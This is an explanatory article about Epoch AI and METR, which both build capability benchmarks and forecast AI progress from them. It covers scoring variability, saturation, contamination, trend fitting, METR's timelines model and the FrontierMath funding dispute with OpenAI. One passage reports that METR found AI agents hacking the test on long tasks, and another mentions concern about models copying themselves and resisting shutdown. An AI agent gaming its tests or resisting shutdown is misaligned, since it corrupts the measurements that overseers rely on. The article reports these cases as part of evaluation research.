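# AI forecasting groups that build and run their own capability tests

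## Benchmarks, trend lines and what a forecaster needs from a measurement

Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) are research organisations that track the progress of artificial intelligence. Both publish graphs of some measure of AI ability against time, with a trend line drawn through the points. Forecasters extend these lines to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level. Both groups also build and run many of the tests that supply the points.

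An organisation that forecasts AI progress and runs its own capability tests produces some of the data it forecasts from. This may improve the data, because forecasters know which measurements are missing and can make them. It may also make the organisation less neutral, because the people who choose and run the tests have a published view of where the trend is heading. Both the benefit and the risk depend on how people test AI models and convert the results into forecasts.

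### Running a model on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether the fixed code works.

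To run a model on GPQA Diamond, the tester puts each question into a standard prompt, chooses settings such as the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), sends the prompt to the model, and extracts an answer from the reply. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used software packages for doing this and finds four different prompt wordings, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI's staff varied the wording and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when they repeated the test without changing anything, so careful testers run a model several times and report the mean.

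Longer tasks need a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. A coding scaffold might let the model open files, edit them and run commands. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers who want to rank models give them all the same scaffold, while those who want to know the most each model can do give each the scaffold that suits it best. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government evaluators, calls for grading to always stay the same across models, but lets testers decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

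A model's score also depends on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on the same command-line tasks under six different resource limits. Failures of the test machinery fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the model's success rate rose.

Small differences like these can add up to a large difference in scores. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model of October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not trace it further, because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. A trend line that mixed the two kinds of score could show a ten-point jump with no change in the model. Testers do not yet have a settled standard to follow. In January 2026,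 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US government's standards institute, NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Saturation, contamination and human baselines

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with its benchmarking staff, the host says that most benchmarks last a matter of months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, considers GPQA a success. Its makers finished it at the end of 2023, and he reckons it saturated only in the winter of 2025. Experts had reviewed every question, which was expensive. Burnham also points out that a saturated test still shows that models can do the tasks in it, but this is little help to a forecaster who needs the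 next data point for a trend line.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation on 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best models on each with the gap that chance alone could produce. It classes 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. That count is uncertain because fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band when the index's settings were changed, although their ranking held up well. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can flag a test on which all the leading models are stuck at a low score. A firmer result is that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to separate the best models less well.

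Contamination occurs when test problems or answers reach a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this by giving benchmark questions to four base models (models that have been through only the first and largest stage of training) and letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. It did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When the researchers counted every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because the model could perhaps have solved some of the recited items unaided. It can also miss other leaks, because it catches only near-exact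 recitation.

A developer can also raise a model's score without any leak by training it on problems that resemble the test. The same paper reports a check on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

The standard defence against leaks is a holdout set, a group of test problems withheld from a developer so that somebody else can check its scores independently. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a government-run programme of this kind, which began in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. Owners of unpublished datasets give them to NIST, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed system. The method depends on the tester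 being separate from the developer, which is why NIST presents itself as a neutral third party. Secrecy may do little to prevent saturation, however. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although their sample included only four private ones and so was unlikely to reveal a modest difference.

A score also needs a human baseline for comparison, meaning the measured time or score of people attempting the same tasks as the models. Many benchmarks lack one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that 52 give no human baseline and only one states how long the people had. The baseline can also vary greatly depending on who attempts the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long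 to fix problems in METR's own software as the programmers who normally maintained the code.

### Why a percentage is hard to forecast

A quantity is easy to forecast when it changes smoothly enough to extrapolate, it has no ceiling nearby, somebody measures it repeatedly in the same way, and a public source reports it so that people can settle earlier disagreements. A percentage score can meet these conditions until it approaches 100.

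Suppose the best model scores 20% on a test in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. Extending this steady rise of 30 points a year gives an impossible 110% for the fourth year. The forecaster cannot tell from the three scores whether to predict 85% or 99% instead.

The usual remedy is to assume that scores follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. In its simplest form it makes the probability of success depend only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

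probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the gap is 0, the exponential term is 1, and the probability of success is one half. With a gap of 1.39, the exponential term is about 0.25, so the probability is 1/1.25, or 80%. Each further increase of 1.39 in the gap multiplies the odds of success by four. If the invented model gains 1.39 in ability each year, its scores are as follows.

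| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.39 | 20% | |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 94.1% | 14 |
| 5 | 4.16 | 98.5% | 4 |
| 6 | 5.55 | 99.6% | 1 |

Ability grows at the same pace throughout, but the scores alone suggest that progress has nearly stopped. On a test of 200 questions, the gain in the sixth year is about two questions, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. Some real tests also have mistakes in their answer keys. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the last two years of progress no longer show in the scores. Scores can also have a floor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model guessing at random on questions with four options already gets 25%.

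When scores are close to a benchmark's ceiling, it is difficult to tell a slowdown from a flawed test or from chance. Forecasters had this problem with SWE-bench Verified. At the end of 2024 the best score was 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median survey forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, while the actual best score was 80.9%. Some respondents had reasoned that scores on the steep part of the curve soon reach the top, which they placed at around 90%. The article describes the shortfall as puzzling, because other analyses had found only 5 to 10% of the problems to be faulty, too few to explain a stop at 81%, and in Epoch AI's own runs 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

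Two measures use the logistic curve to estimate ability from successes and failures. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Unlike a percentage score, ability has no upper limit. Both measures also add a slope to the formula, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty and sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. But if a model succeeds at every task, the curve fits any very high ability about equally well, and the estimate means little. The same problem arises when tasks are too hard for most models. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. Whoever maintains such a scale has to keep finding tasks that the best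 models pass only some of the time.

### Fitting a trend on a logarithmic scale

Many quantities in AI grow exponentially, and on an ordinary graph such growth looks almost flat at first and then very steep. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models' time horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

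The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. Four months gives 2³, or 8 times a year, and 3.6 months gives about 10 times. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used this conversion in early 2026 to argue that progress had sped up from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10. After three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months has grown about 35-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months has grown about 1,000-fold.

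The doubling time estimated from a trend line depends on which points are included in the fit. For example, an invented quantity measures 2, 6, 18, 54 and 540 in five successive years, tripling three times and then growing tenfold. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all five values gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, while using only the last two gives 3.6 months. A forecaster who thinks the final jump began a faster trend will prefer the shorter figure, while one who suspects a fluke will prefer the longer. Arithmetic alone cannot show which is right, and the two forecasts soon differ widely.

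Equal steps in ability on the logistic scale multiply the odds of success by equal amounts, so the scores need no further conversion. Forecasters fit a straight line to them and quote the slope in points per year.

### Settling a forecast

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it using a named source once the outcome is known. Users of the prediction market Manifold can bet on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which will resolve to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI changes its method or set of benchmarks during the year, the person who settles the question will use the latest official scores, but may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if their meaning has changed. A sensible revision by Epoch AI could therefore decide who wins the bet.

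The double role of forecaster and tester matters most here. A group that runs its own tests can hold the scaffold and settings constant, replace a benchmark once it saturates, and publish the result used to resolve a forecast. Each of these jobs involves judgement, and a group that has also made a forecast has a stake in those judgements. The organisers of the 2025 survey faced a small version of this problem. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made his own predictions while also being in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. He therefore committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He was still responsible for the rulings, but anonymity removed the public credit he could have earned from a favourable one.

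## How Epoch AI and METR came to do both jobs

Epoch AI made forecasts from other people's test results before it ran its own tests, and METR tested models for two years before it published a trend line. Both groups took on their second job between November 2024 and March 2025.

### Epoch AI: from trend data to tests

Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they wanted more rigour in a field they thought ran on "hype and vibes". Early in 2022 they published a paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, with figures for more than 100 models. The paper's success led them to found Epoch AI.

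When Epoch AI announced itself in June 2022, its seven founders planned to gather data on past trends in machine learning. They would use the data to build quantitative models to predict when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and work on the models would show them which trends most needed measuring. The plan did not include testing AI systems.

Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and a $1.96 million grant from its main backer, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy also collaborated on research, and one of its staff advised the new group. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, from the end of that year, describes plans for more research on what drives AI progress and how AI affects economic growth.

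Epoch AI began building and running its own capability tests in November 2024. That month it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by OpenAI, and on 27 November it opened its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of test results. The Hub began with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and the hardest questions from a collection of high-school competition mathematics. Epoch AI (2024) explained that people in the field often relied on developers' claims about their own models, and that it wanted to offer independent, standardised results. It also said it would concentrate on the hardest and most informative tests, which saturate last.

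Ten weeks later, Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) described the gaps in published scores more specifically, including leaderboards that were out of date or abandoned. Epoch AI would test old and small models as well as the newest ones, often adding a new model on its release day. It would keep the prompt, reply and score for every question, and link each result to the model's release date, developer and, where available, estimated training compute. Anyone could now plot test scores against the compute figures that Epoch AI had been collecting since 2021, which connected the tests to its earlier work.

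Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, explained in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that his main criterion for working on a benchmark is whether it will improve public understanding of where AI is heading. He chose mathematics because hard problems would show how well AI could handle unfamiliar reasoning. He was less sure about testing models before their release, since a confidentiality agreement could stop Epoch AI from publishing what it learned.

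Epoch AI's *Funders* lists large donations totalling about $13.4 million up to November 2024, of which $13.2 million came from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath was separate, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot of another benchmark in 2024. Testing therefore brought in a new kind of income, from companies whose own models would be tested.

Benchmarking has since become a large part of Epoch AI's work. By June 2026 Epoch AI had pages for 48 benchmarks on the Hub, though other organisations made many of them and ran some of the tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records two additions to the FrontierMath family in 2026. The first is a set of unsolved problems that professional mathematicians have seriously attempted. The second is a set of 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

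Epoch AI's newest tests go well beyond mathematics. In *The Epoch Brief*, the group's newsletter, Stewart (2026) introduced InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research and development, and said the answer so far was "not yet". Two weeks later, in the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described SpireClimb, in which models play a strategy video game by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The same issue reported that none of six models reliably met the group's standards on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports.

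Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch AI, $22.7 million, in October 2026. The grant was more than eleven times the size of the first one and made up nearly half of everything the foundation had given Epoch AI. A profile of Epoch AI on a jobs website lists 30 staff.

### METR: from dangerous abilities to trend lines

METR started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. The team wanted to give early warning of dangerous models. In March 2023 it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the first listed in METR's *Evaluation reports*. ARC Evals then set out a method for testing whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, a combination it called autonomous replication and adaptation. METR later explained the worry on its home page, saying that the possible damage would have no clear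 upper limit if harmful AI systems could copy themselves and resist being shut down.

A safety test of this kind checks whether one model can do something dangerous. The tester can do that without graphing past models or predicting future ones.

According to METR's *Updates*, the team became an independent nonprofit and took its present name on 4 December 2023. Later that month it offered bounties for varied, difficult tasks for testing AI agents, and in May 2024 it began hiring engineers for a project on AI research and development. Through this work, METR was building up the set of tasks it would need to draw a trend line.

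METR's first large grant came in October 2024. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of philanthropists organised through TED, the conference organisation, gave about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million. The money was for developing tests of dangerous capabilities and helping companies and governments run them.

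Five months later METR published its time-horizon paper. The accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, says most of the staff had worked on the project in some way. METR said it did the work because it thought forecasts of AI's capabilities were important for preparing for powerful systems, and because it found existing scores hard to interpret. Models beat experts on exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Most benchmarks also covered too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years. METR measured tasks by how long they take people, which let it put weak early models and strong recent ones on the same scale.

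The post then forecast that, if the trend continued, AI agents would within five years complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR argued that the forecast could still be roughly right despite large measurement errors. If every time horizon were ten times too long, making up the difference would take 3.3 doublings, which at seven months per doubling would delay the predicted date by about two years. This argument works only if the error is roughly the same for all models. If the tasks overstate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, the slope of the trend is also wrong, and the error in the date grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

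The graph made METR much better known than its safety tests had. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a republished *New York Times* profile, calls the graph an industry-wide obsession. METR continued to test models before release and began to review companies' own risk reports. In late 2025 it worked mainly on three areas, capabilities, risk assessment and the monitoring of AI agents, and said that each could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. METR now lists 25 technical staff. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

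### METR's timelines model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher listed first on the time-horizon paper, went from extending a trend to predicting a specific event. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduces an AI Futures Project model from 33 parameters to eight. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it.

The model describes a feedback loop. AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research, so human researchers can concentrate on the rest. Research then goes faster and makes AI software more efficient, which lets AI take over more tasks. The first equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do, f:

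f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C is the computing power available and S is the efficiency of the software, so C × S is the "effective compute" behind the best AI. E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly extra capability turns into automation. The formula is the same logistic curve that benchmark analysts use, with the logarithm of effective compute in place of a model's ability.

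The second equation gives the speed at which software improves:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour. Dividing it by 1 − f spreads the researchers over only the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher β means improvements become harder to find at a faster rate.

A simplified example shows why the model gives a date in the early 2030s. Suppose that AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v is 3, both within Kwa's ranges. In Kwa's model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace held, automation would proceed as follows.

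| Share of tasks automated | Human labour on each remaining task | Effective compute, relative to the 50% level | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5 times | 1/8 | January 2026 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 | Late 2026 |
| 75% | 4 times | 27 | Early 2028 |
| 90% | 10 times | 729 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | 100 times | 970,000 | Early 2032 |

In the full model, the pace does change. Automation speeds research up, while harder problems and slower growth in compute after 2029 hold it back. Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges of plausible values. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 in a later passage.

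Extra labour raises research output less than a reader might expect from the table. If α is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour per task only triples output. Growth in compute contributes more, and the largest uncertainties are β and v. Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" and doubts that anyone could check the model against the past, because AI did very little of this research before 2025.

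Kwa, a METR researcher, did not use time horizon, METR's best-known measurement, in his model. The AI Futures Project's model does use it, and Kwa objected that one of that model's parameters, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was "too poorly defined" to settle that parameter. His own near-term figures for compute growth are in line with Epoch AI's estimates.

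No future time-horizon result could directly confirm or refute the forecast, which makes a simple kind of bias less likely. But Kwa also wrote that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. So a leading author of METR's measurements has a public position on how fast AI will advance. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter attributes the model to "a METR researcher" and does not present it as the organisation's own forecast.

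### The case for combining the jobs

Forecasters know which measurements they lack. Kwa's forecasting model depends on how much AI research is already automated and how quickly better AI models automate more of it. He suggested several ways to find out, including randomised trials of how much AI speeds people up and analysis of the records that coding agents leave. METR was already working on both. A week after his forecast, it published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 such records from its own technical staff. Epoch AI's tests of older models meet a similar need. Trend lines require results from older models, but a company launching a new model has little reason to retest a rival's model from three years ago.

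People who run tests also see how the results came about. METR's winter progress report describes a trial in which software developers worked with and without AI. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The raw figures probably understated how much AI helped, but an outside forecaster who saw only the average would have had no reason to adjust it.

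The opposite error can occur when AI agents cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks in spring 2026 that looked successful until staff found that the agent had hacked the test. If nobody had read the records, those runs would have counted as real successes and made the trend steeper.

None of this requires testers to publish forecasts. They could release their records and let others draw the trend lines, as Epoch AI already does for many of its results. But contamination forces testers to keep some of their best evidence private. The argument for having one organisation do both jobs is therefore strongest for deciding what to measure and checking private results, and weaker for predicting when AI will reach some milestone.

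The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, combines forecasting and testing differently. Its ForecastBench measures how accurately AI systems predict future events compared with human forecasters. The answers cannot leak into training data, because nobody knows them when the systems make their predictions.

Epoch AI and METR have also become closely connected. Together they built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reports that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Epoch AI also lists a 2025 engagement with METR to build a software engineering benchmark, and it publishes METR's results on the Hub as *METR Time Horizons*. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a co-author of FrontierMath, now works at METR, as does Ajeya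 Cotra, whose forecasting model was one of the first that Epoch AI analysed in 2022. Agreement between the two groups' trend lines is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no tests or staff.

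## FrontierMath and OpenAI: funding, access and independent scores

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems, could see most of the answers, and announced a record score six weeks after the benchmark's launch. Epoch AI has since published evidence on whether this access inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, but it can compare only small groups of problems.

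### How the benchmark works

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to create it. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that models would not have seen it in training. Its answer had to be one that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a symbolic expression (one public problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19). The chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics was meant to be below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and a second review of a sample found errors in about one in 20, a much lower rate than Epoch AI found when it audited the whole benchmark in 2026.

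Requiring checkable answers makes grading easy and objective, but it excludes problems that ask for a proof, which is what research mathematicians mostly produce. It also leaves room for shortcuts. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone comments on two of his problems that OpenAI's models had solved. The solutions were valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

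FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original design had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in mid-2025. Epoch AI published ten of the 300 and two of the 50 as examples, leaving 290 and 48 for testing.

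During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem from 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million, because newer models kept reaching the old limit. When the benchmark launched, none of the six leading models Epoch AI tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

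### How OpenAI's role became public

The November paper did not name OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch but received it only ahead of OpenAI's 20 December announcement of o3, a new reasoning model.

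OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI released the fifth version of its paper on the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the answers.

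In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the post most believed only Epoch AI would use them. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologized. Besiroglu said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

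The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not disclose the funding to all contributors. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the project, as long as it did not name OpenAI. It told only some of them. That information would have been enough for a mathematician who objected to working for any AI company to decide whether to contribute.

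### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI owned all 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark in-house whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch AI to run it.

The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems and solutions. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement covered only training, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. For example, its researchers could build ten experimental versions of a model, run them all on FrontierMath and continue with the best. Over many rounds, this can raise the score above what the same model would get on fresh problems, even if no FrontierMath problem enters the training data.

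Outsiders could not check that OpenAI kept to the agreement, so Epoch AI planned a holdout set. Besiroglu's first statement in January 2025 implied that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, said in the same week that Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch AI also described the set as unfinished in its formal account. The version of the benchmark with all 300 problems is dated 28 February 2025, so the holdout set was probably completed about ten weeks after the o3 score it was meant to check.

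For the holdout in Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI planned to withhold 50 randomly chosen solutions from OpenAI but share the problem statements. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI ended up with all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them, leaving 53 solutions withheld. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems, and OpenAI had the other 28 with their solutions.

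Holding out problems protects them only partly, because testing a model means sending it the problems. Epoch AI ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the text of the held-out problems passed through OpenAI's servers, but the answers did not. For data security, Epoch AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers, which is possible only when a developer releases its model for others to run.

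### Why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch AI's

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a much lower score than OpenAI had announced. Several press reports covered the gap, including Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. A similar gap had already appeared with the smaller o3-mini model. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt when it could use Python, and called the figure provisional.

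| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% (December 2024 version) | about 10% (released version) |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | over 32% | 11% |

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons why the two organizations' scores differ: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, allowed more computation, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

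The change of problem set cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. Assuming the later set of 290 kept the earlier problems, o3 would still have scored 16% if it had failed every added one. It would have scored 12% if it had also lost credit for ten solved problems because Epoch AI made them public. In the same worst case, o3-mini would have scored about 17%, but Epoch AI measured 11%.

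More computation could explain much of the rest. Glazer read the reasoning records from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and found them extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes and starting again. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from the model. He also noted that OpenAI's announcements of both models had included a second, much lower score.

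Later experiments give some idea of how much extra computation helps. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit on text and 29% with a limit ten times higher. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 46% of them at least once. The last figure overstates what repetition would add to a real score, because a model with 32 candidate answers still has to choose the right one. But it shows that a model can solve many problems that it misses on a single attempt.

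The released o3 also differed from the December version. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation found a similar drop on its own tests, measuring significantly worse reasoning in the released model than in the December version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

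OpenAI could have achieved o3's score by training or tuning the model on problems it could see. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that it had. He said that OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after it fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model for the announcement. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, though the problems had little time to influence the model, since they were written in autumn 2024 and o3 was announced that December.

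The gap between the two scores is weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI had the answers to most of the problems in Epoch AI's run, so a released model that had memorised them would have done well in that test too. Cheating would explain the fall from 25% to 10% only if the December version had learned the answers and the released version had not, which is possible but less likely than a change in computing budget.

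The o3-mini scores by difficulty tier are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 28% of Tier 3 problems, barely below its overall score, but in Epoch AI's run with medium reasoning effort it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Memorised answers would produce similar scores across tiers, as in OpenAI's results, because a number is no harder to recall when the problem is difficult. Long reasoning could also produce similar scores, if the extra time helps most on hard problems.

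### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it could see?

A more direct test compares a model's success on problems OpenAI could see with its success on problems Epoch AI held out. If access helped, the model should do better on the visible ones. Epoch AI has reported this comparison for three successive OpenAI models on Tier 4, starting with its *FrontierMath Tier 4* in October 2025.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI could see | Solved of the 20 held out |
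|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had been fitted to the problems OpenAI had seen. This is accurate, but 48 problems are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

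Suppose a model solves six of the 20 held-out problems, or 30%. A gap is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. To reach that threshold on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, the model would have to solve at least 17 of the 28 visible problems, or 61%. Luck affects both counts, so the test would often miss even a real advantage of that size. If the model's true success rates were 70% on visible problems and 30% on held-out ones, the test would detect the difference about three times in four. If they were 50% and 30%, a gap that would matter a great deal in a ranking of models, the test would detect it only about one time in four.

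The results also suggest that the held-out problems may be easier for AI than the visible ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7%. The models' results are not independent evidence, because the three models tend to solve the same problems. If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison could hide a moderate advantage on the visible ones. Epoch AI could check this by splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models in the same way. Those companies had seen neither group, so any gap in their models' scores would reflect difficulty alone.

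The low scores on the visible problems are more informative than the gap. GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had held for months. A model trained to recall those answers would not have failed so many, however hard the other 20 problems were. The results therefore rule out wholesale memorisation, but OpenAI could still have gained a subtler benefit by using FrontierMath scores to choose between experimental models.

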